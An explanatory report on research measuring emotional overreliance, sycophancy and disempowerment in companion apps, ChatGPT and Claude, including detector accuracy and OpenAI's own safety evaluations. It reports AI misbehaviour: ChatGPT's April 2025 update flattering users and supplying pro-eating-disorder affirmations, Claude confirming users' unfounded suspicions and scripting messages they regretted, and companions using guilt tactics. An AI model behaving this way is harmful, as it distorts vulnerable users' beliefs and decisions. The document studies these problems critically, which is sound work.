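In data donation, users give researchers a copy of their own records. This gets around the provider's control of the logs and lets people decide whether to take part. The most detailed example for companion apps is *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analysed chats that Replika and Character.AI users had donated to an earlier project, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025).

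That project surveyed 303 adults, of whom 167 agreed to donate chats. Thirty-seven of them supplied only screenshots, so Nguyen and colleagues left them out, which reduced the group to 130 people with 155 transcripts. They then removed 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-played stories. This left 114 conversations from 110 people. (The earlier project also followed 110 people as they talked to a research chatbot for four weeks, but that was a different selection.)

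Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, and three to five of them read each conversation. Suppose Mara, the companion-app user imagined earlier, had quarrelled with her sister. If she turned to the character to calm down, the annotators would label her message emotional dependence. If she asked it to judge whether her anger was justified, they would label that emotional deference, because she would be giving it authority over her own feelings. If she told it that nobody else understood her, they would label that an exclusivity claim.

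At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The figures differ so much because a single labelled message is enough to count a whole conversation. Five conversations contained 61% of the labelled messages, while the typical conversation with at least one had four.

The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The two most common behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all labels. Companion apps are designed for both, and the researchers say that neither is harmful in itself. Behaviours closer to the ordinary meaning of overreliance were much rarer. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 conversations and exclusivity claims in five. Five users indicated that the AI reduced their need for other people, and one described returning compulsively after trying to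 stop.

The logs may have been too short to show more. Only 63 donors had usable timestamps, and half of those donors had histories covering about two and a half hours or less. Records that short would not show a person struggling over several months to give up an app.

### Separating behaviour from harm

The researchers call their scheme the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. It lists the 14 behaviours separately from 35 harms to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. This separation lets researchers test whether a behaviour such as overreliance tends to come with harm, which they couldn't do if its definition already included harm.

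To count as relational harm, a bad experience had to be caused or made worse by the AI. One donor told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking his name. The annotators could count his distress at that reply, but not his distress at the affair. They found relational harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%, even if the donors had been a random sample of users.

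The lists of behaviours and harms overlap. The harms include "dependency" and "attachment", which are hard to tell apart from the behaviour called emotional dependence. That behaviour coincided with a harm 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the harm was dependency or attachment. Some of the association between behaviour and harm therefore comes from the definitions. A stricter test would leave out dependency and attachment, or measure harm outside the chat with a questionnaire.

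Some of the harms came from replies that seem reasonable. One woman despaired when the chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she could not afford one. Another felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests. The taxonomy classifies what happened to the user, not whether the AI behaved badly, so an investigator looking for manipulation would also have to label the AI's messages. They could use the categories from the Reddit study.

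### How well software found the behaviours

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the annotators' labels. They built a separate yes-or-no detector for each behaviour and ran three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, on their own machines to avoid sending the chats to an outside company. Each detector judged one message at a time and could see up to five messages on either side of it.

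They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. They counted a detector as satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for messages with the behaviour, and the average of that score and its F1 for messages without the behaviour was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector. The table gives the best score for nine behaviours.

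| Behaviour | Labelled messages | Conversations | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its advice on personal matters | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Emotional dependence | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Emotional deference | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Exclusivity claims | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
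| Less need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The two failures are among the behaviours that would worry a clinician most. The perfect score for feeling less alone means little, since it rests on at most seven messages, and Kimi found none of them under any settings. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each behaviour and reported the best result on the same data they used to choose it. A fair test of the best combination would need new conversations.

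A larger problem is that one in five messages in the test sets showed the behaviour, far more than in the real chats. The best detector for emotional dependence found 77.5% of cases, and 79% of its flags were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the other messages. Only 1.4% of users' messages in the full collection showed emotional dependence, and at that rate only about 18% of the detector's flags would be right. The real figure might be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the negative examples difficult. They say their scores do not estimate precision in normal use.

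They therefore recommend watching for patterns that recur or occur together, and responding mildly at first. For example, a user who keeps asking the AI to settle emotional questions might see a prompt to write down their own view before it answers. They add that a detector alone should never justify a drastic response.

### Detectors meant to run during a chat

Two other projects built detectors to intervene during a conversation. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a language model instructed to read each exchange and either let it pass or issue a warning. SHIELD looks for five problems, including guilt tactics that prolong a conversation and replies that discourage human relationships.

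The team wrote 100 test prompts with the help of language models and tested five chatbots with them, which produced 498 usable exchanges. One of the researchers, a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these and missed 26, a sensitivity of 59%. It also wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 acceptable replies it checked, a specificity of 95%. Of its 60 warnings, 63% were therefore correct. When the team used Llama Guard 4 as the monitor instead, it caught none of the 64, but it is a general-purpose safety classifier built for other dangers.

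The second detector looks for signs of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment to a character. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested it on 30 conversations written by Anthropic's Claude. Ten were parasocial, ten were sycophantic but not parasocial, and ten were neither. After every message, Claude read the conversation so far and judged it five times.

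| Votes needed to block | Parasocial blocked | Sycophantic wrongly blocked | Neutral wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect score in the top row depends on requiring a unanimous vote. With a simple majority, the detector confused flattery with attachment more often than not. Twenty harmless conversations are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly blocked one in eight harmless conversations would still have about a 7% chance of blocking none of the twenty. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot.

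There are good reasons to doubt that either result would carry over to real chats. Claude wrote the conversations and then judged them, so the examples probably matched its own idea of a parasocial relationship. The examples were also blatant. The detector blocked every parasocial conversation within the first three messages, and one after the user's opening line, which called the chatbot the only source they trusted. Real attachment can take months to develop and look like ordinary friendliness for most of that time. SHIELD's test, like the single-prompt benchmarks, had only one exchange per conversation.

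The donated chats support this doubt. Treating the AI as a genuine companion is the behaviour in them that most resembles a parasocial relationship, and even the best detector for it only just reached the 0.70 threshold. The models and definitions differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that a provider should test any such detector on real conversations labelled by humans before letting it interrupt users.

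### Who is missing from the records

People tend to write reviews when they are annoyed and to post screenshots when a reply is funny, touching or shocking. The 29.3% from Reddit therefore describes chats that forum members thought worth sharing and excludes the ordinary ones that nobody posted.

Donation could distort the results in either direction. In the project that Nguyen and colleagues drew on, 55% of those surveyed agreed to donate. *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) describes another study in which 244 of 1,131 Character.AI users (22%) agreed. People with the most intimate chats may be the least willing to share them, which would hide harm. But those most attached to a companion may be the most eager to talk about it. The 110 donors were all English-speaking adults, so their chats provide no direct evidence about teenagers.

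People who give up an app also drop out of its records, but researchers can still follow up with them through surveys. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied Reddit), about a quarter of the people who answered again had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers could still ask them how they were. However, most of the original participants did not return. The team applied a statistical correction for this, which depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

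The figures also depend on how each study treated role-play. The Reddit study included it, and most of the physical aggression it found was in role-played scenes, some of which users may have wanted. Nguyen and colleagues excluded more than a quarter of their transcripts as pure storytelling. This avoids mistaking a character's feelings for the user's, but it could miss people who were hurt during a story. Some partly fictional conversations remained, including one of the 12 with relational harm, which centred on a fictional breakup.

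For these reasons, none of the three kinds of record can show how common manipulation or harm is among users. Measuring that would require a random sample of all conversations over a known period, which only the provider can draw, and some way to learn how the users fared.

### Consent and privacy

The donors agreed to let researchers analyse their chats and publish excerpts, but the partners, relatives and friends they discussed did not. The reviewers and Reddit users did not explicitly agree to take part in research either, although their posts were public. All three teams reworded or anonymised the passages they published to prevent people from tracing the writers through a search engine.

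Continuous monitoring by a provider would raise the same problem for every user. To notice growing dependence, the company has to keep analysing users' most private conversations with its product. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the company could use the resulting profile to increase engagement. A list of users who find it hard to leave would be as useful for selling subscriptions as for keeping users safe. A regulator that required such monitoring would also need to restrict who could see the results and how long the company could keep them.

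## OpenAI's measurements of emotional reliance on ChatGPT

OpenAI can sample from all of ChatGPT's conversations, follow the same users for months and change the product for some of them. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with the MIT Media Lab, announced two studies that used this access. One looked at existing users, and the other was a randomised trial.

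### Existing users of voice mode

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode, because the researchers expected speech to encourage more emotional conversations than typing. They compared a random sample of these people with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

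A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey may have missed many of the people the team most wanted to hear from, because answering was voluntary and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

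To study the conversations themselves, the team wrote 25 classifiers. Each used a language model to check for one thing, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The team ran them on more than 3 million conversations and kept only the results, so nobody read the chats. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most people rarely or never triggered any given classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rates stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a small group. The team could not tell whether ChatGPT or changes in those people's lives had caused the increases.

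A provider that looked only at averages would miss these few people. But the study can't show how common emotional attachment is on ChatGPT as a whole, because it covered only voice users and deliberately included the heaviest users. The team also checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples. Still, among about 400 people who also answered the survey, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers measured something real.

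### The month-long trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 2,539 adults, 981 of whom completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

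Because participants were randomly assigned, the study supports causal conclusions, but only about differences between the versions of ChatGPT. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text. After adjustment for time spent, people with either voice ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent, with less problematic use, than people with text. These differences were small. The largest coefficient was −0.11, for the effect of the engaging voice on emotional dependence, measured by a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

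Adjusting for time makes these results harder to interpret, because the version people received affected how long they talked. If the engaging voice made people more dependent by keeping them talking longer, the adjustment would remove that part of its effect. The people who dropped out could also have differed between the groups.

In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, with more problematic use. This is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk. Those who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so isolation could have led to some of the heavier use. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but this can't account for something that happened during the month, such as a breakup.

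Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change might have come from holidays or the season. The trial first measured emotional dependence at the end of the first week, so it missed any dependence that formed in the first few days.

Comparing the two studies shows why random assignment is useful. On the live service, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to use voice, there was no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. The difference on the live service probably arose because people who wanted emotional conversations chose voice. With only the live-service figures, a company might have concluded that voice makes people emotional.

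Another set of classifiers labelled 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of messages in text. This could be a sign of pressure, but Fang and colleagues suggest voice mode may simply have cut people off before they finished speaking.

### The flattering update of April 2025

About five weeks after announcing these studies, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks, and much of the account is unflattering.

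The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had found a more extreme version of this in a simulation.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live traffic, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and had not yet added its research on emotional reliance to them. It weighed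 the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just become a training reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well in such a test. The testers' unease was vaguer, but they were judging the behaviour itself.

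The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, users complained about the new behaviour, and some tested how far it would go. One who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI says it was watching early usage and feedback, and the problem was clear by Sunday. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first, shorter explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Commenting on that explanation on his blog, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story (Willison, 2025).

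Detection after release therefore took about three days. That is quick, but flattery is easy to recognise in a screenshot. Users would have been much less likely to notice a model that made a few lonely people more dependent over several months.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would consider blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The new tests alone may not be enough, since such tests often missed the manipulation in that simulation.

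### How many people OpenAI says are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates for the whole service. The table shows these estimates multiplied by 800 million weekly users, which Dataconomy (2025) gives as a minimum.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
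| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. On these figures, the number is between 1.2 million and 2.4 million, depending on the overlap. The estimates cover a single week, so the number over a year would be larger if different people show the signs in different weeks.

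OpenAI's definition of concerning attachment is close to emotional overreliance. Its main example is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. However, the estimate counts people whose messages "indicate potentially heightened" attachment. OpenAI did not assess the users themselves or establish that ChatGPT had caused their attachment.

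OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to measure and that some of its flags are false. The announcement does not give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct for its errors. Suppose 0.15% is the share of users the classifier flagged. If it found 90% of real cases but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 other users, the true share would be 0.056%, or about 445,000 people. If it found only half of the real cases and flagged no one wrongly, the true figure would be 2.4 million. The 1.2 million figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

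### The clinicians and the 97% score

OpenAI based these measurements on detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and good and bad replies. The company wrote the guides and had outside mental health experts review the definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 clinicians helped with the wider project by writing model answers, rating replies or giving advice.

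When several clinicians rated the same ChatGPT reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and how much depends on the mix of replies. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. If only a fifth were undesirable, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". The clinicians rated replies, not users, so their agreement doesn't show how accurately the company identified attached users.

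OpenAI reported three improvements in how ChatGPT handled emotional reliance after an update on 3 October. The measurements differ in who judged the replies and which older model OpenAI used for comparison.

| How OpenAI measured it | Older model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model grading replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations | August version of GPT-5 | Compliance rose from 50% to 97% |
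| Estimate from live conversations | August version of GPT-5 | Non-compliant replies fell by about 80% |
| Clinicians rating 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Undesired replies fell by 42% |

The first result is the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment, as judged by a grading model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores as 50.7% for the August model and 97.6% for the newer one. It explains that the company built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which partly accounts for the August model's low score. The result therefore doesn't show that half of ordinary replies had been bad. It also doesn't show that 97% of attached users received good care, because a reply could comply with the policy without helping the user.

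OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to train the new model and to grade its replies, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the grading model scores highly. The clinicians' result gives some reason to suspect this. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had reported that GPT-5 was already better than earlier models at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the clinicians' comparison with the older GPT-4o should have shown a larger improvement than a comparison with the August GPT-5. Instead, it showed the smallest improvement of the three. The clinicians may have been stricter than the grading model or read harder conversations.

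Together, the three results make it likely that ChatGPT's replies improved considerably, but none of them shows that people became less dependent on it. The fall of about 80% in live conversations is the most relevant figure for users, although it depends on OpenAI's classifiers and definitions.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before a release and published the next results within weeks. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, described as a more conversational model, scored 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6% for the October model, so the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early live measurements also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating. Six months earlier, it had promised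 to let such problems block a release, but the addendum does not specify what score would have blocked this one.

The addendum also shows how much the score depends on the test. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% in October but 68.8% in November. The model was the same, so OpenAI must have changed the test questions, the grader or something else about the measurement. On the November test, the October update raised compliance by 30 points instead of 47.

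In December, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 did better on its emotional reliance tests, according to dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users. The company had introduced parental controls the previous September and was now planning to let adults name a trusted contact, which could allow warning signs to reach someone outside the company.

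OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, describes a more demanding test. Another model plays a difficult user and reacts to what ChatGPT says, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. The test addresses OpenAI's admission a year earlier that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two largely comparable and says it saw no increase in bad replies in live experiments.

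A score of 96.1% per reply is less reassuring in a long conversation. If failures occurred independently, about 55% of twenty-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with about 20% at a score of 98.9%. Both figures would be lower if failures cluster in certain conversations, as they probably do. The test cases were also deliberately hard. The card warns that readers generally should not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, so the published scores can't show a trend from October 2025 to August 2026.

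The August card also included OpenAI's first separate tests for users under 18, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance, about the same as its predecessors. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the next model did better. Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the August card updates the estimate that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment. Both report whether live results got better or worse, but not how common bad replies were.

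### Checks from outside

Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. Huang and colleagues applied their own rules in their test, while OpenAI tests for breaches of its own policy, so the violations they found by GPT-6 Astra don't contradict OpenAI's scores.

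Such tests can't verify the 0.15% figure, because verifying it would require access to users' conversations. OpenAI's October announcement mentions no outside audit of that figure. The MIT researchers were partners in the trial, and four of its eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The team had approval from an ethics board and registered its questions in advance, which limits selective reporting in the trial but not in OpenAI's later measurements. OpenAI published the instructions for its original classifiers, so others can at least run them on donated chats, but the October announcement only summarises its taxonomies.

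*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of 29 November 2026 based on a document that an employee shared without OpenAI's approval. According to the document, about 15% of conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other problems between people. OpenAI's researchers also warned that the chatbot's relationship advice could inflame emotions. A test for attachment to ChatGPT would miss this possible route to relational harm, because someone could follow bad advice about a partner without being attached to the chatbot.

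Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of employees who read disturbing ChatGPT messages but cannot keep up with them. So even a provider with complete logs may have too few people to act on what its classifiers find.

### When the company marks its own work

OpenAI defines unhealthy attachment, builds the classifier, chooses the test cases, trains and grades the model, and decides which results to publish. These choices can make the published results too favourable even if nothing is falsified. A slightly narrower definition of attachment would lower the number of users counted as affected, and a test built from an old model's worst failures would make the new model look much better. OpenAI also has reasons to prefer favourable results, because it competes for users and several states are suing it over harm to them.

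However, OpenAI has published embarrassing results, including the April review and the lower scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. It also estimated that more than a million people a week may be unusually attached to its product, although no outsider had better evidence that could have forced it to disclose this. These disclosures make deliberate concealment less likely, but they don't show whether the classifier is accurate. Anthropic's later study of 1.5 million Claude conversations has the same problem, because Anthropic also analysed its own logs.

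OpenAI could also test whether a model that scores better on emotional reliance is better for people. It already assigns users at random to different models in A/B tests, and could ask consenting users in each group about their loneliness and dependence several months later. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so OpenAI would have to recruit volunteers instead of quietly adding questions to an ordinary product test.

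An auditor checking the 0.15% figure could have clinicians read the conversations of several hundred flagged users, mixed with those of unflagged users and without the labels, to see how many of the flags were right. This would be more efficient than reading a random sample of chats, because 10,000 users would include only about 15 real cases. Finding the cases that OpenAI missed would be harder. Even if its classifier had missed as many people as it found, they would make up only about 15 in every 10,000 unflagged users, so the auditor would need a second, more lenient classifier to choose whose chats to read. The auditor would also need either the users' consent or a legal power to inspect the logs.

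## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate about 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's logs for their potential to undermine the user's own judgement. Anthropic was looking for cases that OpenAI's published estimates, which count signs of attachment, psychosis and suicidal intent, would miss. For example, someone might feel no attachment to a chatbot but end a friendship because the chatbot called the friend toxic.

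### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers call the problem situational disempowerment. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, Mara might give Claude her side of a quarrel with her sister. If Claude tells her that her sister is certainly jealous, Mara may form a false belief, which the study calls reality distortion. If Claude calls the sister toxic and Mara adopts that judgement without asking what she herself values in a sister, that is value judgement distortion. If Claude writes an angry message and Mara sends it unchanged, although she cares more about keeping the peace, that is action distortion.

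People can take advice without being disempowered. A doctor strongly influences what patients believe and do about their health, but whether this disempowers them depends on how the doctor uses that influence. A transcript usually shows the influence but not the user's real values or what happened next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not it did.

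They also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Vulnerability covers crises, distress and isolation. Attachment means a strong emotional bond with the AI, and dependence means needing it to get through daily life. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior whose judgement outranks one's own. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

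This overlaps only partly with emotional manipulation. Flattery that overrides someone's judgement would count as both, but none of the seven scales focuses on pressure from the AI, such as a guilt trip when the user leaves. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated". They typically asked Claude for a verdict or a script, and Claude supplied it.

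### Rating chats that nobody reads

The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" on every scale.

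Opus also wrote short descriptions of the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers read these summaries and illustrative, non-verbatim quotations instead of the chats. The approach comes from Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations without exposing them. *Clio* (2024) reports that it sorted 19,476 artificial chats into the right categories 94% of the time, and that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But sorting chats by topic is probably much easier than telling whether someone has surrendered their judgement.

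To check the severity ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. The conversations were in English, and users had shared them with Anthropic by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers deliberately included many that looked severe, so the check does not show how accurate Opus was on ordinary conversations, where severe cases are rare. In a separate test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first screening step wrongly removed about 12% of those with a moderate or severe rating on at least one scale.

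The privacy protection lets a company study intimate conversations without its staff reading them, but it also prevents an outside assessor from opening a flagged chat to check whether the flag was right. The assessor can't tell whether a user who called Claude "Master" was in distress or playing a game, and can't contact the user to find out. Summaries are a poor substitute because, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, they did not always match the transcripts. They may also omit rare problems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, explains that the tool removes small groups of chats, for example those with fewer than 50, because summarizing so few people's chats could reveal who they are.

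The summaries exposed one error in the ratings. Among 539 conversations flagged for moderate or severe authority projection, the second most common pattern was users casting themselves as the master and Claude as the servant, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

### How common the warning signs were

The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary. Each is a share of all the conversations sampled, including the technical ones.

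| | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

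The severe rates depend heavily on where Opus drew the line between moderate and severe. For value judgements, moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones. If Opus had wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes alone could account for the whole severe rate. For actions, about one in fifty would be enough. The 96% agreement doesn't rule this out, because it counts a moderate conversation rated severe as "within one level". Mistakes in the other direction would hide severe cases, so the true rates could also be higher. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

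These rates are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15% for heightened attachment, which is a share of weekly users. Someone who opens twenty chats in a week could appear in Anthropic's sample twenty times.

The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. The paper gives a rate of around 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle with moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate would therefore fall if more people used Claude for programming, even if the rate for relationships stayed the same. For a companion app, where most conversations are personal, the relationships rate is a more useful comparison than the overall rate,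 though a different model and different users could produce a very different result.

In conversations with reality distortion potential, Claude tended to endorse what the user already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user returned with a more elaborate version of the suspicion. Claude rarely invented facts. Some of these users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and others that they were prophets. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which Claude had no way of knowing. In action distortion, Claude usually wrote complete scripts for users. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

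All four amplifying factors correlated with higher disempowerment potential. Part of this correlation may come from overlapping definitions, as in the study of donated companion chats. For example, the study illustrates a severe value judgement problem with a user who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance, which would also be a good example of authority projection. The same model also rated both the amplifying factors and disempowerment potential from the same text.

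### From potential to actual harm

The researchers also looked for what they call actualised disempowerment, meaning signs in the chat that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting an action or describing something they did because of a false belief. They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270).

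One summary describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, writing "it wasn't me" or saying they should have trusted their own intuition, and some reported being blocked or rejected. In another group of about 50 cases, people adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs and acted on them, such as by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended.

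This is better evidence of harm than a rating of its potential because it includes consequences that users reported, but it doesn't prove that Claude caused them. Someone who regrets a message to an ex might have written a worse one without Claude, and the log has only the user's account of the ex's reply.

Sharma and colleagues think the two percentages are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the researchers had only a handful of genuine examples to check these classifiers against, and false flags would raise the percentages. Opus looked for actual harm only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe, and it had rated about 7,200 that way for reality distortion. If it wrongly flagged 5% of those, the errors would account for half of the 720 cases.

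The study found no actualised value judgement distortion in the main sample, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred. The team could not find any real examples when building the classifier for it, so nobody knows whether the classifier would detect one.

### Why approval is a poor alarm

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time and rated ones for longer. The researchers applied the same scales to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of these conversations, and in a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions.

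User approval fell below average in chats with signs that the user had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief. A company that looked for problems in its thumbs-down ratings might therefore find a user who regretted a message to an ex, but would probably miss one who had become convinced that the neighbours were spying on them.

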